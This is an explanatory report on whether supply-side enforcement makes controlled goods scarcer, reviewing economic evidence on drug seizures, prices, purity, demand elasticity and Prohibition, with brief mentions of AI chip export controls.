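# Does supply-side enforcement make controlled goods harder to get? Evidence from drugs, AI chips and model weights

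## What would it mean for enforcement to reduce availability?

Supply-side enforcement is government action against the people who produce, move or sell a good, rather than punishing or treating its users. States have used it most heavily against illegal drugs, but they also use it to keep some legal goods from certain buyers. The United States, for instance, restricts exports of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, and policymakers have discussed similar limits on model weights, the files of learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Officials use this approach for much the same reason in each case. They cannot watch every would-be buyer, so they try to make the good hard to get.

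Most of the evidence on whether enforcement reduces availability comes from drugs, where governments have spent heavily for decades. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter 2010) puts American spending on drug control in the late 2000s at about $40 billion a year, with roughly three-quarters going to enforcement. Enforcement's share of Dutch drug-control spending was about the same in 2003, despite the Netherlands' reputation for leniency.

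### Where enforcement acts

Plant-based drugs pass from farmers to processing laboratories, then to exporters and smugglers, then to wholesalers and street dealers. Crop eradication targets farms by spraying or uprooting coca and opium poppy. Precursor control targets laboratories by limiting sales of the chemicals drug makers need, many of which have ordinary industrial uses. Interdiction stops and seizes goods between the producer and the final market, in the air, at sea or at a border. Arresting and imprisoning sellers mostly targets the last stages of the chain, and it takes the largest part of the American enforcement budget.

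Export licensing suits goods with lawful makers, because the government can find these firms and they have a business to lose. A firm must ask permission before it ships the good abroad, and the government can refuse or attach conditions. The weakness of licensing is diversion, the redirection of legally sold goods to a forbidden buyer or use.

The number of people officials would have to reach varies greatly between stages of the supply chain. Caulkins and Reuter cite estimates that more than 2 million people in Afghanistan grew poppy or harvested opium in the mid-2000s, and that roughly 1 million Americans sell cocaine at retail in a given year. They calculate that a metropolitan area of a million people has about 3,300 cocaine sellers, so a few hundred simultaneous arrests, which police would consider a large operation, would remove about a tenth of them. The exporting and smuggling stage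 probably involves the fewest people, but Caulkins and Reuter doubt that even this stage is a real bottleneck, because plenty of competent people are ready to enter the trade.

That readiness is one source of displacement, the movement of production, routes or sellers to another place or channel after enforcement. Buyers also adapt through substitution, switching to a different product when the first becomes scarce or expensive. Either can undermine an operation that met its own targets. Police may close a port to smugglers without buyers inland noticing, or make heroin scarce in a city whose heroin users then buy something else. A claim about availability therefore has to specify which good and which buyers it covers.

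### What a buyer has to give up

Availability means how easily a would-be buyer can get a good. It depends on the price, the quality of what the buyer receives (for drugs, mainly purity), the time it takes to find a seller, the wait for delivery, and the risk of arrest, robbery or fraud. Enforcement reduces availability if it makes any of these worse and the others don't improve, even if the price stays the same.

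Suppose a dealer charges $40 for a half-gram bag of powder that is 60 per cent pure. The customer gets 0.3 grams of the drug, at about $133 per pure gram. Then police seize the wholesaler's stock. To avoid arguing with his regulars over money, the dealer keeps the bag size and price the same and stretches his remaining supply with filler until the purity is 30 per cent. The customer now pays about $267 per pure gram, twice as much as before, but a survey of bag prices would show no change.

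The dealer could also have kept the purity up and run out. He tells people to come back on Thursday. A customer who used to buy in ten minutes now spends three days trying strangers, one of whom robs him. Neither price nor purity changes this time, so a researcher would detect the shortage only by asking about delay and risk.

The standard way to account for dilution is to use the purity-adjusted price, the price of a fixed amount of the pure drug. Caulkins and Reuter defend this measure because filler costs dealers almost nothing and users care about the drug itself, and because adjusted prices often track treatment admissions and emergency-department visits much more closely than raw prices do. The adjustment matters in practice because much of the effective price change during real disruptions comes from changes in purity.

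Search and waiting time are harder to study, and the same essay does not cover availability systematically because so few data exist. It reports that heavy users tend to know several suppliers, which suggests that routine policing adds little to their search time. Buyers did struggle to find a seller during the sharpest disruptions, such as in 1969, when the United States all but closed the Mexican border to marijuana smugglers. In the extreme case, the market stops clearing and some buyers cannot get the good at any price, as happened to some American motorists seeking petrol during the 1973 oil embargo.

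The form a shortage takes also affects who profits from it. Higher money prices and longer searches both deter some purchases, but only higher prices bring dealers more money for each gram they still sell. How many purchases a price rise deters depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by one per cent.

### Compared with what, and for how long?

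People who argue about whether drug enforcement works are often making different comparisons. The prohibition effect is the difference between banning a good and having a legal market for it, while the marginal effect is what more enforcement changes once a ban exists. Caulkins and Reuter point out that a courier firm would carry a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, whereas the price of a kilogram of cocaine rose by about $13,500 on the journey. That gap is a prohibition effect, and it doesn't show what a larger customs budget would add. They think it possible that even halving American interdiction funds would change little, because the remaining patrols would still push smugglers into the same expensive precautions.

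So prohibition can make cocaine many times more expensive even if the last billion dollars spent on enforcement had almost no effect. A government restricting a good for the first time should look to something like the prohibition effect, while one adding agents to a decades-old ban should look to the marginal effect. Evidence about one effect is a poor guide to the other.

A reduction in availability may also be temporary. In most of the disruptions that Caulkins and Reuter review, prices returned to their old level within a year or two, as suppliers changed their methods or replaced what they had lost. Even a temporary shortage can have lasting benefits. It can prevent some overdose deaths, and some users enter treatment when supplies tighten and don't all go back to their earlier habits. Most people who ever start using a drug do so within a narrow range of ages, so a shortage that spans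 those years may prevent some of them from starting.

Missouri may have seen a delay on a larger scale. Methamphetamine was popular on the West Coast by 1995 but had not yet spread through Missouri, where it was widely used fifteen years later. Legal consumer goods usually spread much faster. Caulkins and Reuter suggest that enforcement may deserve some credit for sparing the state a decade or more of deaths, though they concede that there is almost no direct evidence on this. Temporary shortages can also do harm, and some researchers blame them for more needle sharing and therefore more HIV.

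### Why seizure totals mislead

Police and customs agencies often announce how many tonnes they seize, partly because seizures can be counted. The amount seized is the total flow multiplied by the share that officers intercept, and nobody observes either factor directly. Suppose smugglers send 100 tonnes towards a country and officers catch 10. The next year officers catch 20. That could mean the interception rate doubled and 80 tonnes got through instead of 90, or that the flow doubled, the rate stayed the same and 180 tonnes got through. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) says smugglers' countermeasures also affect the amount seized, and urges caution about inferring trafficking from seizures.

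European cocaine shows how badly seizure totals can mislead about availability. According to the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) review *Drug supply, production and precursors* (2026), the weight of cocaine seized in the EU rose by 471 per cent between 2014 and 2024. Over the same decade, the retail price fell and average purity rose by 44 per cent, according to EUDA's *Cocaine* (2026).

The amount of cocaine seized then fell from 419 tonnes in 2023 to 330 tonnes in 2024. The number of separate seizures rose, however, so the fall is weak evidence that the trade shrank. EUDA attributes the pattern to new routes and methods. The *European Drug Trends Monitor* (2026), from the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), cites police and judicial sources who describe a deliberate move to loads of under 100 kilograms, so that traffickers lose less when one is seized. Cocaine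 residues in wastewater rose in 48 of 85 European cities between 2024 and 2025 and fell in only 16, which suggests that cocaine had not become scarce.

A fall in seizures can also reflect a real fall in supply. UNODC's *Drug supply>>Seizures* shows that the weight of opiates seized worldwide fell by 65 per cent between 2020 and 2024, which UNODC links to the Taliban's ban on poppy growing and the running-down of old stocks. The seizure figures are consistent with this explanation, but it is credible mainly because separate crop surveys found that the Afghan harvest was 95 per cent smaller in 2023 than in 2022.

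A large seizure does not necessarily make drugs scarce, because suppliers can usually replace what they lost at wholesale cost, far below the street value that agencies often quote. When Canadian police seized about 100 kilograms of heroin in Vancouver in September 2000, researchers compared the city's heroin market in the 30 days before and after and detected no change. Caulkins and Reuter allow for an exception when a seizure accompanies the break-up of an organisation that moved a large share of the supply. Even then, the loss of smuggling capacity is what reduces supply, and the seized drugs are only a sign of that loss.

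### Separating enforcement from everything else

Even with better measures of availability, it is hard to tell what effect enforcement has, a problem economists call identification. Police chiefs send officers to places where drug sales are growing. Cities with many arrests may therefore have cheap, plentiful drugs even if every arrest makes drugs slightly more expensive. Someone who simply compared cities would then wrongly conclude that arrests make drugs cheaper.

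Raw arrest counts are also misleading, because a dealer cares about his risk per kilogram sold. If a market grows tenfold while enforcement grows fivefold, that risk halves during what looks like a crackdown. Demand also shifts over the same period. American cocaine prices fell sharply in the 1980s as imprisonment rose, but the market was also expanding and sellers were becoming more efficient. Caulkins and Reuter warn that falling prices and growing use in such a period do not by themselves show that enforcement was counterproductive; prices might have fallen further without it.

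Looking at price and consumption together helps distinguish a fall in supply from a fall in demand. Both reduce consumption, but the purity-adjusted price rises when supply shrinks and tends to fall when demand shrinks. Without price data, a drop in use or deaths is consistent with either.

The most convincing studies examine a sudden intervention whose date has little to do with the state of the market, such as the day a chemical control takes effect. Demand for an established drug rarely changes much within a few weeks, so an abrupt jump in price at that moment is unlikely to come from a change in demand. Researchers then look for a comparison market with the same background trends that the intervention does not affect. For an operation against cocaine, this could be cocaine in another country or heroin in the same country. Caulkins and Reuter observe that American cocaine prices move more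 closely with American heroin prices than with European cocaine prices, which favours heroin in the same country. But many people use both drugs, and if a cocaine shortage leads them to buy more heroin, it affects the heroin market too.

A good study also needs several indicators that different bodies collect for different purposes. Purity figures from police seizures are weak evidence on their own, since a new police operation changes which drugs are seized. The case is much stronger if hospital visits and treatment entries shift in the same month. Monthly data are useful because most disruptions last less than a year. Most price reports are annual, and an annual average can hide a severe shortage in the spring.

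### What researchers can still measure

A primary aim of drug enforcement is to raise the retail price, and the National Research Council's *Informing America's Policy on Illegal Drugs* (2001) called accurate price data critical for judging enforcement. American researchers had better price data then than they have now.

From about 1981, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) gave outside analysts detailed records, known as STRIDE, of the price and purity of drugs its agents had seized or bought undercover. It stopped sharing them in 2017, and Midgette and Reuter (2026), in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, consider the simplified public replacement of limited use for analysis. They date the end of the Arrestee Drug Abuse Monitoring programme, which interviewed people in local jails about what drugs they bought and how much they spent, to 2013, though other writers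 say 2014. Its loss matters because arrestees include many of the heavy users who account for most consumption and whom household surveys tend to miss.

The Drug Abuse Warning Network, which tracked drug-related visits to emergency departments, began in 1980, lapsed for some years in the 2010s and returned on a much smaller scale. SAMHSA, the federal health agency that ran it, stopped collecting new data on June 13, 2025, according to its *Drug Abuse Warning Network (DAWN)* (2025) page. Brookings' *The cost of chaos* reports that federal statisticians also published no updates of overdose deaths from October to December 2025, and that the government dismissed the staff who oversaw the national household survey on drug use.

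Other data sources exist, but none replaces the old price series. Many European cities analyse wastewater, which gives a cheap and almost immediate estimate of how much of a drug a community consumes. According to EUDA's *EU Drug Markets*, this method does not show how many people took the drug or how pure it was. It also does not measure prices, so it cannot by itself distinguish a supply shortage from a fall in demand. The United States has been slower to adopt it. The White House drug-policy office has funded a six-site study along the southwest border and lists a national system among its priorities for 2026. Laboratories that test street samples provide some of the purity data that STRIDE did. One at the University of North Carolina had analysed more than 23,000 samples from 42 states by August 2026, though some states outlaw such testing.

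Researchers have also used what drug users write online. Midgette and Reuter note that Reddit posts were important to the recent argument that a supply shock helped bring down American fentanyl deaths after mid-2023. People who post about drugs are not representative of drug users, but their complaints are dated and mention dealers with nothing to sell and failed searches that a price series would miss.

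## Why would enforcement raise the price, and by how much?

The usual explanation of how enforcement makes drugs more expensive comes from *Risks and Prices*, a 1986 essay by the policy researchers Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman. They assume that drug dealers are in business to make money, so when enforcement raises dealers' costs, dealers charge more and some customers buy less. Caulkins and Reuter revisited the theory in 2010 and still thought it was right on average and in the long run, but they described several situations in which prices can behave differently for years.

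### How a dealer's risk becomes a buyer's cost

A dealer loses drugs, cash and vehicles when police seize them, and he may go to prison. He can't call the police when someone robs him, so he also runs a greater risk of injury or death than a shopkeeper does. Staying hidden costs money too. Simple machines could dilute and package cocaine far more cheaply than people do by hand, but the police might find the equipment.

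People accept risks like these only if the pay makes up for them, which is why miners and deep-sea divers earn more than construction workers doing otherwise similar work. Suppose each dealer in a group faces a 50 per cent chance of a prison term that they would want $500,000 to serve. Each then needs an extra $250,000 to make the work worthwhile. Half of them will stay free and keep the money, and the other half will have been paid only half of what they would have wanted for going to prison.

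Competition passes these costs on to buyers. If the price doesn't cover the risk, some dealers leave the trade and the price rises. If the price more than covers it, newcomers enter and undercut the existing dealers. The idea that drug markets are competitive was controversial in 1986, but Caulkins and Reuter report that researchers now widely accept it. They also give a breakdown of what American cocaine buyers were paying for in 1990:

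| Component | Share of retail price |
|---|---|
| Compensation for risk of violence | 33% |
| Compensation for risk of prison | 24% |
| Retail labour | 13% |
| Importing | 12% |
| Seized drugs and assets | 8–11% |
| Higher-level labour | about 3% |
| Money laundering | 2–4% |
| Packaging, processing and stock | about 2% |
| Wholesale price in Colombia | 1% |

Compensation for prison and violence makes up more than half of the price, and almost all of the importing cost is also payment for risk. The figure for violence is probably out of date, because it comes from Washington, DC, in the late 1980s, when cocaine selling had attracted many violent young men. Cocaine users are much older now, and Caulkins and Reuter think the sellers probably are too.

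Most of the price builds up near the street, because a street dealer spreads his risk over very little cocaine. Caulkins and Reuter imagine a smuggler who moves 500 kilograms a year and demands $5 million for his risks, which adds $10 a gram. A street dealer who sells half a kilogram a year and demands only $50,000 has to add $100 a gram. Real prices follow the same pattern in figures published in 2009, with a kilogram of pure cocaine costing about $2,400 when it left Colombia, $19,000 on arrival in Los Angeles, $27,000 when dealers sold it by the ounce and $122,000 at retail.

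Reuter and Kleiman therefore expected that putting importers and high-level distributors at greater risk would raise retail prices only modestly. They were not optimistic about street policing either, because the cocaine and marijuana markets were so large and few of the final sales took place in public.

### What a seizure costs

If officers seize a share *s* of everything smugglers send, smugglers have to send 1/(1 − *s*) kilograms for each kilogram they want to deliver. At a seizure rate of one-third, they send 1.5 kilograms. The extra half-kilogram costs them only the export price.

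A kilogram of cocaine might cost $2,000 to replace in Colombia and sell for $100,000 on an American street (round numbers for illustration). If officers seize 10 per cent of shipments, a smuggler has to send 1.11 kilograms to deliver one, at a replacement cost of $2,222. If they seize 20 per cent, he has to send 1.25 kilograms, which cost $2,500. Doubling the seizure rate therefore adds $278 to the cost of delivering a kilogram, or about 0.3 per cent of its retail value.

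Real prices give almost the same result. Drug Policy Facts' *UNODC Estimates of the Wholesale Price of Cocaine* lists a typical Colombian price of $1,654 a kilogram in 2018. AlterNet's *'Cocaine has never been more affordable' — thanks to Trump*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, gives an American retail price of $60 to $75 for a gram of pure cocaine. At these prices, the same doubling adds about $230 a kilogram, or between 0.3 and 0.4 per cent of the retail price. Replacement is cheaper still for anyone who can buy before the final processing. WOLA (2023), a research and advocacy group on Latin America, reports that the price of coca paste in the Colombian department of Nariño fell from $450–$600 a kilogram to about $375 during a slump in the coca trade.

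Raising the seizure rate adds much more to smugglers' costs when the rate is already high. Going from 80 to 90 per cent doubles the amount they have to send to deliver one kilogram, from 5 kilograms to 10, and adds $10,000. Seizures also cost more later in the chain. A kilogram already in the United States might cost $15,000 to replace, so raising the seizure rate there from 10 to 20 per cent adds about $2,080.

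This arithmetic leaves out the crew who go to prison. The economists Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, include punishment in a formula for the price in a competitive market:

*P* = (*c* + *A*)(1 + *θ*) + *θF*

Here *c* is the cost of supplying a kilogram without enforcement, *A* is what the smuggler spends on avoiding detection, and *F* is the punishment for each kilogram caught, expressed in money. The odds of being caught, *θ*, equal the probability of capture divided by the probability of getting through. If *A* and *F* are zero, the formula gives the same answer as the seizure arithmetic.

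Doubling the probability of capture from 10 to 20 per cent raises *θ* from 0.11 to 0.25. With *A* unchanged, the price rises by 0.139 × (*c* + *A* + *F*). Suppose the smuggler spends nothing on avoidance but regards the punishment as equal to losing $20,000 for each kilogram caught. The price then rises by $3,056, compared with $278 if there were no punishment. So an interdiction campaign that also puts smugglers in prison could raise the import price far more than one that only seizes cocaine.

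### From the import price to the street price

Economists disagree about how such an increase affects the retail price. In the additive model, imported cocaine is a raw material, and each dealer passes on the extra dollars he paid for it. If the import price doubles from $15,000 to $30,000, the retail price rises from $100,000 to about $115,000, or slightly more because dealers lose some stock along the way.

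In the multiplicative model, dealers' other costs rise in proportion to the value of the drugs they carry. For instance, a more valuable package is more tempting to an employee or a rival, so the dealer spends more to protect it or loses more when someone steals it. Doubling the import price then doubles the retail price to $200,000. Kleiman (1991) pointed out in *Modelling Drug Markets* that if much of the cost of retail dealing rises this way, interdiction matters more than earlier analyses, including his own with Reuter, had suggested.

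The table applies both models to the illustrative prices above, with cocaine at $2,000 on export, $15,000 on import and $100,000 at retail.

| Change | Added to import price | Retail rise, additive | Retail rise, multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure rate doubles from 10% to 20%, lost cocaine only | $278 | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Same, with punishment worth $20,000 per kilogram caught | $3,056 | 3% | 20% |
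| Import price doubles | $15,000 | 15% | 100% |

Losing cocaine to seizures has little effect on the retail price in either model. The choice of model matters much more if enforcement can substantially raise the risks of smuggling.

American cocaine prices in the 1980s and early 1990s fitted the multiplicative model well. But except during occasional shortages, prices were falling at every level, and Caulkins and Reuter suggest that a common cause, such as the growth of the industry, may have lowered them all. They think pricing may be additive among high-level wholesalers and multiplicative near the street, where the drug is most expensive per gram.

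Europe seems to have had a natural test recently. UNODC's *Global cocaine market* estimates that the cocaine theoretically available for consumption worldwide may have quadrupled between 2015 and 2024. In Belgium and the Netherlands, wholesale prices fell from the mid-€20,000s per kilogram or more to about €15,000–16,000 in 2025, according to GI-TOC. That is a fall of about 40 per cent, or €10 a gram. GI-TOC describes street prices as stable at €45–65 a gram and concludes that dealers have kept the difference.

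But GI-TOC also reports that €50 used to buy 0.9 to 1 gram at 30–40 per cent purity and now buys 0.6 to 0.7 grams at 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of these ranges, the price of a pure gram fell by nearly a third, from about €150 to about €103. That is much closer to the multiplicative prediction than to the additive one.

That result depends heavily on the earlier purity figure, which looks low. UNODC's *Cocaine purities* gives an average retail purity of 59 per cent across reporting countries in 2024. If European street cocaine was already that pure, the price of a pure gram hasn't fallen. GI-TOC did no laboratory testing and relied partly on criminal sources, so its figures aren't enough to show whether the price fell.

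Both models also assume that dealers notice a change in risk and respond to it. Caulkins and Reuter give reasons to expect a slow response. Drug-dealing businesses almost never lose money in the accounting sense, so a dealer whose profits no longer justify the risk of prison doesn't go bankrupt and may carry on for years. People also misjudge probabilities and give too little weight to distant punishments. *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* (Pollack and Reuter, 2014) found little evidence that greater risks raise prices, even at the level of the market that enforcement targets. Slow adjustment may be one reason, though Pollack and Reuter also considered the available studies few and flawed.

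### How buyers respond

*The price elasticity of demand for illicit drugs*, a systematic review from the Australian Institute of Criminology, puts the average elasticity at about −0.9, so a 10 per cent price rise reduces demand by about 9 per cent. The response varies by drug and appears to be greatest for amphetamine-type drugs, although few studies cover them.

Becker and colleagues use a lower figure of about 0.5, from an earlier analysis of the literature, and warn that estimates vary widely. They vary partly because researchers study different groups. Surveys of the general population tend to find buyers more responsive to price than measures that reflect heavy or dependent use.

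Buyers also respond more to price when they have more time. Caulkins and Reuter cite a study of opium in the interwar Dutch East Indies that found an elasticity of 0.7 in the short run and about 1 in the long run. The corresponding figures for Taiwan between 1895 and 1945 were 0.48 and 1.38. A three-month price spike may therefore reduce consumption less than a permanent rise of the same size would.

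If the elasticity were 0.9 at every price, the 15 per cent rise in the additive example would reduce consumption by about 12 per cent, and the doubling in the multiplicative example would reduce it by about 46 per cent. Under additive pricing, the $278 from extra seizures would reduce consumption by about a quarter of one per cent.

Elasticity also determines how a price rise affects dealers' revenue. When elasticity is below 1, demand is inelastic, so purchases fall by a smaller percentage than the price rises. At an elasticity of 0.9, a 10 per cent price rise leaves total spending almost unchanged. At 0.5, the same rise increases spending by about 4.5 per cent, and some users may steal more to pay for their drugs.

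### Why inelastic demand makes enforcement costly

Becker and colleagues accept that enforcement raises prices and cuts consumption, but they argue that its cost is hard to justify when demand is inelastic.

Suppose a city buys 100 kilograms of a drug at $100,000 a kilogram, spending $10 million. A crackdown raises both suppliers' unit costs and the price by 20 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, purchases fall to about 90 kilograms, but spending rises to $10.8 million. In a competitive market with constant unit costs, suppliers make no profit beyond what compensates them for their work and risk, so all $10.8 million goes on real costs such as boats, lookouts and years in prison. The drug trade therefore uses more of society's resources to supply less of the drug, even without counting the police budget.

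A tax of $20,000 a kilogram on a legal version of the drug would raise the price to the same level and, if demand stayed the same, reduce purchases by the same amount. Suppliers would use only $9 million in resources, and the government would collect $1.8 million. Becker and colleagues conclude that a well-chosen tax is always better than a well-chosen level of enforcement, as long as legalisation doesn't increase demand much and the government can punish untaxed sellers heavily enough to make selling legally more attractive.

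They also work out how harmful a drug would have to be for prohibition to be worthwhile. Even if policing cost nothing, the harm an extra gram does to society would have to exceed the gram's value to the user divided by the elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 0.5, the harm has to be more than twice the value to the user. At the Australian review's average of 0.9, the threshold drops to about 1.1 times that value. So even someone who accepts the model could reach a different verdict on prohibition by using a newer estimate of the elasticity.

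The assumption about demand is the weakest part of the comparison with a tax, and Becker and colleagues concede that the evidence for it is unclear. Kleiman argues that illegality reduces consumption even if the price stays the same, because some people are reluctant to break the law and illegal products are harder to find and less reliable. If legalisation brought in many new users, the tax would have to be much higher to hold consumption down.

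Another objection is that Becker and colleagues measure the drug's value to users by what they will pay, but a dependent user may pay a great deal for something he wishes he could give up. A government that gives less weight to willingness to pay would accept a higher cost of enforcement.

Bans may also be easier to enforce than taxes. Becker and colleagues cite the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer's argument that possessing a banned good is itself evidence of a crime, whereas police can't easily tell whether someone has paid tax on a legal one. Becker and colleagues reply that the threat of punishment would drive most untaxed sellers out of business, leaving the police with few cases to investigate. That depends on whether the government can make the threat credible.

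### When the effect should be large

Cocaine is a difficult target because many people can supply it and replacing a lost shipment costs very little. Enforcement should have a larger effect on a good with few suppliers, because the same number of investigators can put each supplier at greater risk and a few arrests can remove much of the market's capacity. Caulkins and Reuter find it credible that the American LSD supply dried up around 2001 because a few key producers were imprisoned.

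The effect will last longer if new suppliers are slow to appear. In an established cocaine market, the dealers who remain after a wave of arrests can order more from their own suppliers. In a new market this may be impossible, because people learn high-level dealing mainly by working with someone who already does it. If the number of customers is growing faster than the number of dealers, nobody else can yet supply what an arrested dealer sold. Caulkins and Reuter therefore expect enforcement to work better against small and growing markets, though they admit they have little direct evidence.

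Seizures also raise the price more when the good is expensive to replace relative to its final price. If a smuggler had to pay $80,000 for a kilogram that sold for $100,000, raising the seizure rate from 10 to 20 per cent would add about $11,100, or 11 per cent of the final price, instead of 0.3 per cent. Goods with a high factory price, such as advanced AI chips, are closer to this case than cocaine is.

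Finally, a shortage raises the price most when buyers have no good substitute. Suppose enforcement removes a fifth of the supply. If buyers can switch easily and the elasticity of demand is 2, the price has to rise by about 12 per cent to bring demand down to the remaining supply. If they have poor substitutes and the elasticity is 0.5, it has to rise by about 56 per cent. In the second case, the remaining suppliers take in 25 per cent more than the whole market did before, which gives newcomers a strong reason to enter. The shortage will be brief unless something other than money, such as scarce equipment or expertise, keeps them out.

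## Has tougher enforcement made cocaine and heroin scarcer?

American drug policy since 1980 is close to a full-scale test of whether making dealing riskier makes drugs more expensive. In 1980, American prisons held about 24,000 people whose most serious offence was a drug crime. *An empirical analysis of imprisoning drug offenders* (Kuziemko and Levitt, 2004) estimates that they held nearly 400,000 twenty years later. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that a cocaine seller's risk of prison was more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985. Yet over the same period the price of cocaine, adjusted for purity and inflation, fell by about three-quarters, and heroin prices also fell substantially.

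Most of the fall in cocaine's price came in the 1980s. The price changed little in the 1990s, then dropped by about another 25 per cent between 2000 and 2007. It occasionally jumped, but never for long.

### Why prices fell

In the early 1980s, the risk to each cocaine dealer may have risen less than the prison figures suggest. The market may have grown faster than the number of sellers in prison, which would have made selling safer in 1985 than in 1981. Market growth doesn't explain later years, because the estimated numbers of chronic cocaine users and chronic heroin users each fell by about a third between 1988 and 2000 while the prison population kept growing. Those estimates rest on weak data, and an earlier version showed heroin use recovering in the mid-1990s, but neither version shows the market expanding over the whole period.

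Falling demand, as heavy users aged, died or quit, could explain why prices drifted down after 1990, but not why they fell steeply in the 1980s, when total cocaine consumption was rising.

Suppliers may also have become more efficient. Smugglers shifted their main point of entry from Miami to the southwest border during the 1980s. Retail selling moved from well-off people supplying their friends to full-time dealers in street markets. Kuziemko and Levitt think lower prices and higher consumption point to a large increase in supply, perhaps because cartels, smugglers and retailers had all become better at their work. The cocaine boom may also have made heroin cheaper, because police and courts deal with both drugs and had less time to spend on each kilogram of heroin.

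Dealers may also have needed less compensation for the risk of violence as people in the trade aged. Between 1992 and 2006, the share of cocaine treatment patients who were under 30 fell from 40 to 26 per cent. Caulkins and Reuter mention a theoretical model in which imprisoning violent dealers lowers the price by making the trade safer for everyone else. They also suggest that released dealers, who struggle to find legal work, may return to the trade and replace those just arrested.

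So researchers can't tell from the fall in prices alone what effect enforcement had. They have to compare the market with a legal one, or with one in a place with less enforcement.

### Illegal drugs compared with legal goods

Miron (2003), in *The Effect of Drug Prohibition on Drug Prices*, tried to estimate what cocaine and heroin would cost if they were legal. Earlier writers had compared the street price with the price of the crop and attributed the whole difference to prohibition. Miron pointed out that legal products can also cost hundreds of times as much as their raw materials.

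| Product | Retail price as a multiple of the raw material's price |
|---|---|
| Ground coffee from a shop | 3–3.5 |
| Cigarettes | 30 |
| Espresso from a coffee bar | 126–148 |
| Black-market cocaine | 262 |
| Hot chocolate from a coffee bar | 441 |
| Beer in a bar | 556 |
| Black-market heroin | 844 |

If legal cocaine and heroin had the same markup as espresso, black-market cocaine would cost about twice as much as legal cocaine, and black-market heroin about six times as much as legal heroin. With the markup of ground coffee, the ratios would be about 80 for cocaine and in the hundreds for heroin. Miron thinks espresso is the more plausible comparison because street drugs are also sold in small, processed portions. But the estimates depend heavily on the comparison, and using hot chocolate would imply that prohibition has made cocaine cheaper, which is hard to believe given what smugglers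 charge.

Miron also found that black-market cocaine sold at a similar price to legal cocaine, which doctors use as a local anaesthetic and laboratories use in research. But only one company made bulk cocaine legally in the United States, and the DEA had found that foreign manufacturers charged 13 to 22 per cent of its price. After correcting for this apparent monopoly, Miron estimated that black-market cocaine cost four times what it would in a competitive legal market.

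His heroin estimate required more guesswork, because American doctors can't prescribe heroin. He started with the laboratory price of $4,680 a gram. He divided this by 10.9, because laboratory morphine cost up to that many times as much as medical morphine, and then by 5.7, assuming heroin had the same monopoly markup as cocaine. The result was about $75 a gram, roughly a nineteenth of the black-market price for the same small quantity.

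Miron's final estimates were that prohibition multiplies the price of cocaine by 2 to 4 and the price of heroin by 6 to 19. Earlier researchers had suggested 10 to 40 for cocaine and hundreds for heroin. His figures are lower partly because illegal sellers avoid taxes, regulations and advertising, which he estimates account for about half the price of a legal product.

Miron's comparison assumes that governments would tax legal drugs like any other good. They would probably tax drugs more heavily, and Miron thinks taxes could double or triple the price without creating a black market. Legal cocaine might then cost about as much as illegal cocaine, but legal heroin would still be cheaper than illegal heroin.

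These estimates also leave out the time and trouble of finding a seller. Miron argues that drugs were already easy to find, citing surveys from 1985 to 1997 in which more than 40 per cent of American high-school seniors said they could get cocaine fairly or very easily. But no more than about 13 per cent had used it in the previous year, so probably many of the students who said it was easy to get had never tried to buy any.

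### Drinking during Prohibition

American Prohibition, which banned the sale of alcohol from 1920 to 1933, offers evidence on quantity as well as price. There were no reliable sales figures for illegal alcohol, so Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated drinking from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. They found that consumption fell at first to about 30 per cent of its previous level, then rose to between 60 and 70 per cent within several years. It barely changed when Prohibition ended, and returned to roughly its old level only later.

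The early recovery makes sense if a ban is most disruptive before illegal suppliers have had time to organise. It is harder to explain why drinking didn't jump when Prohibition ended. If the ban was still reducing consumption by a third in its final years, lifting it should have had a visible effect. Something else, such as lower incomes in the Depression, may have kept people from drinking more.

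Miron's later work suggests a smaller effect. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (1999) concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it. One possible reason for the modest effect was that Prohibition hadn't raised alcohol prices very much. In *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, Dills and Miron (2003) used state death rates from liver disease to estimate that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis by about 10 to 20 per cent. Earlier state bans had little effect. Some of the decline in cirrhosis happened before 1920, so simply comparing the years before and after Prohibition would overstate its effect. Cirrhosis also takes years to develop and mainly affects heavy drinkers, so it isn't a good measure of how much everyone else was drinking.

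### More arrests and more prisoners

Pollack and Reuter's review found little evidence that enforcing an existing cocaine ban more strictly raises prices, even though its test was fairly lenient. A crackdown on smugglers could pass by raising the import price without affecting the street price. They questioned whether countries that already enforce bans strictly gain anything from stricter enforcement, given the economic cost of imprisonment and the harm it does to people.

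In *Yet Another Dimension of the Ineffectiveness of Supply-Side Interventions*, a commentary on the review, the economist Mejía (2014) agreed that the effects appeared to be small. But he thought Pollack and Reuter should have put more emphasis on how rarely enforcement changes for reasons unrelated to the drug market. He also noted that the small effects seemed to contradict studies that find crackdowns cause violence. A common explanation for the violence is that scarcity raises drug revenues, which gives traffickers more to fight over. If so, prices must have risen somewhere, and the studies in the review may have missed the increase.

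Kuziemko and Levitt provide the best-known evidence that tougher enforcement raises prices. They used the DEA's records of undercover purchases to estimate the price of cocaine in each state and year. They tested whether the price rose more in states where drug arrests per resident, or the share of arrests leading to prison, had risen more. They controlled for permanent differences between states and for changes that affected the whole country in a given year.

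An additional 280 drug arrests a year for every 100,000 residents was associated with cocaine prices 12 to 22 per cent higher. For an 8-percentage-point rise in the chance that an arrest led to prison, the estimates ranged from a 2 per cent fall in price to a 9 per cent rise, and none was statistically significant. Kuziemko and Levitt calculated that the increase in both arrests and imprisonment between 1985 and 1996 had made cocaine 5 to 15 per cent more expensive. Their working paper, *An Empirical Analysis of Imprisoning Drug Offenders* (2001), had put the increase at 10 to 15 per cent.

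Even the top of that range is small compared with the fall in prices. Suppose a gram of cocaine fell from $100 to $25 over two decades and that enforcement raised the final price by 5 to 15 per cent. Without the extra enforcement, the gram would have cost about $22 to $24. Kuziemko and Levitt thought the policy was unlikely to have been worth its cost, even though they estimated that it reduced violent and property crime by 1 to 3 per cent.

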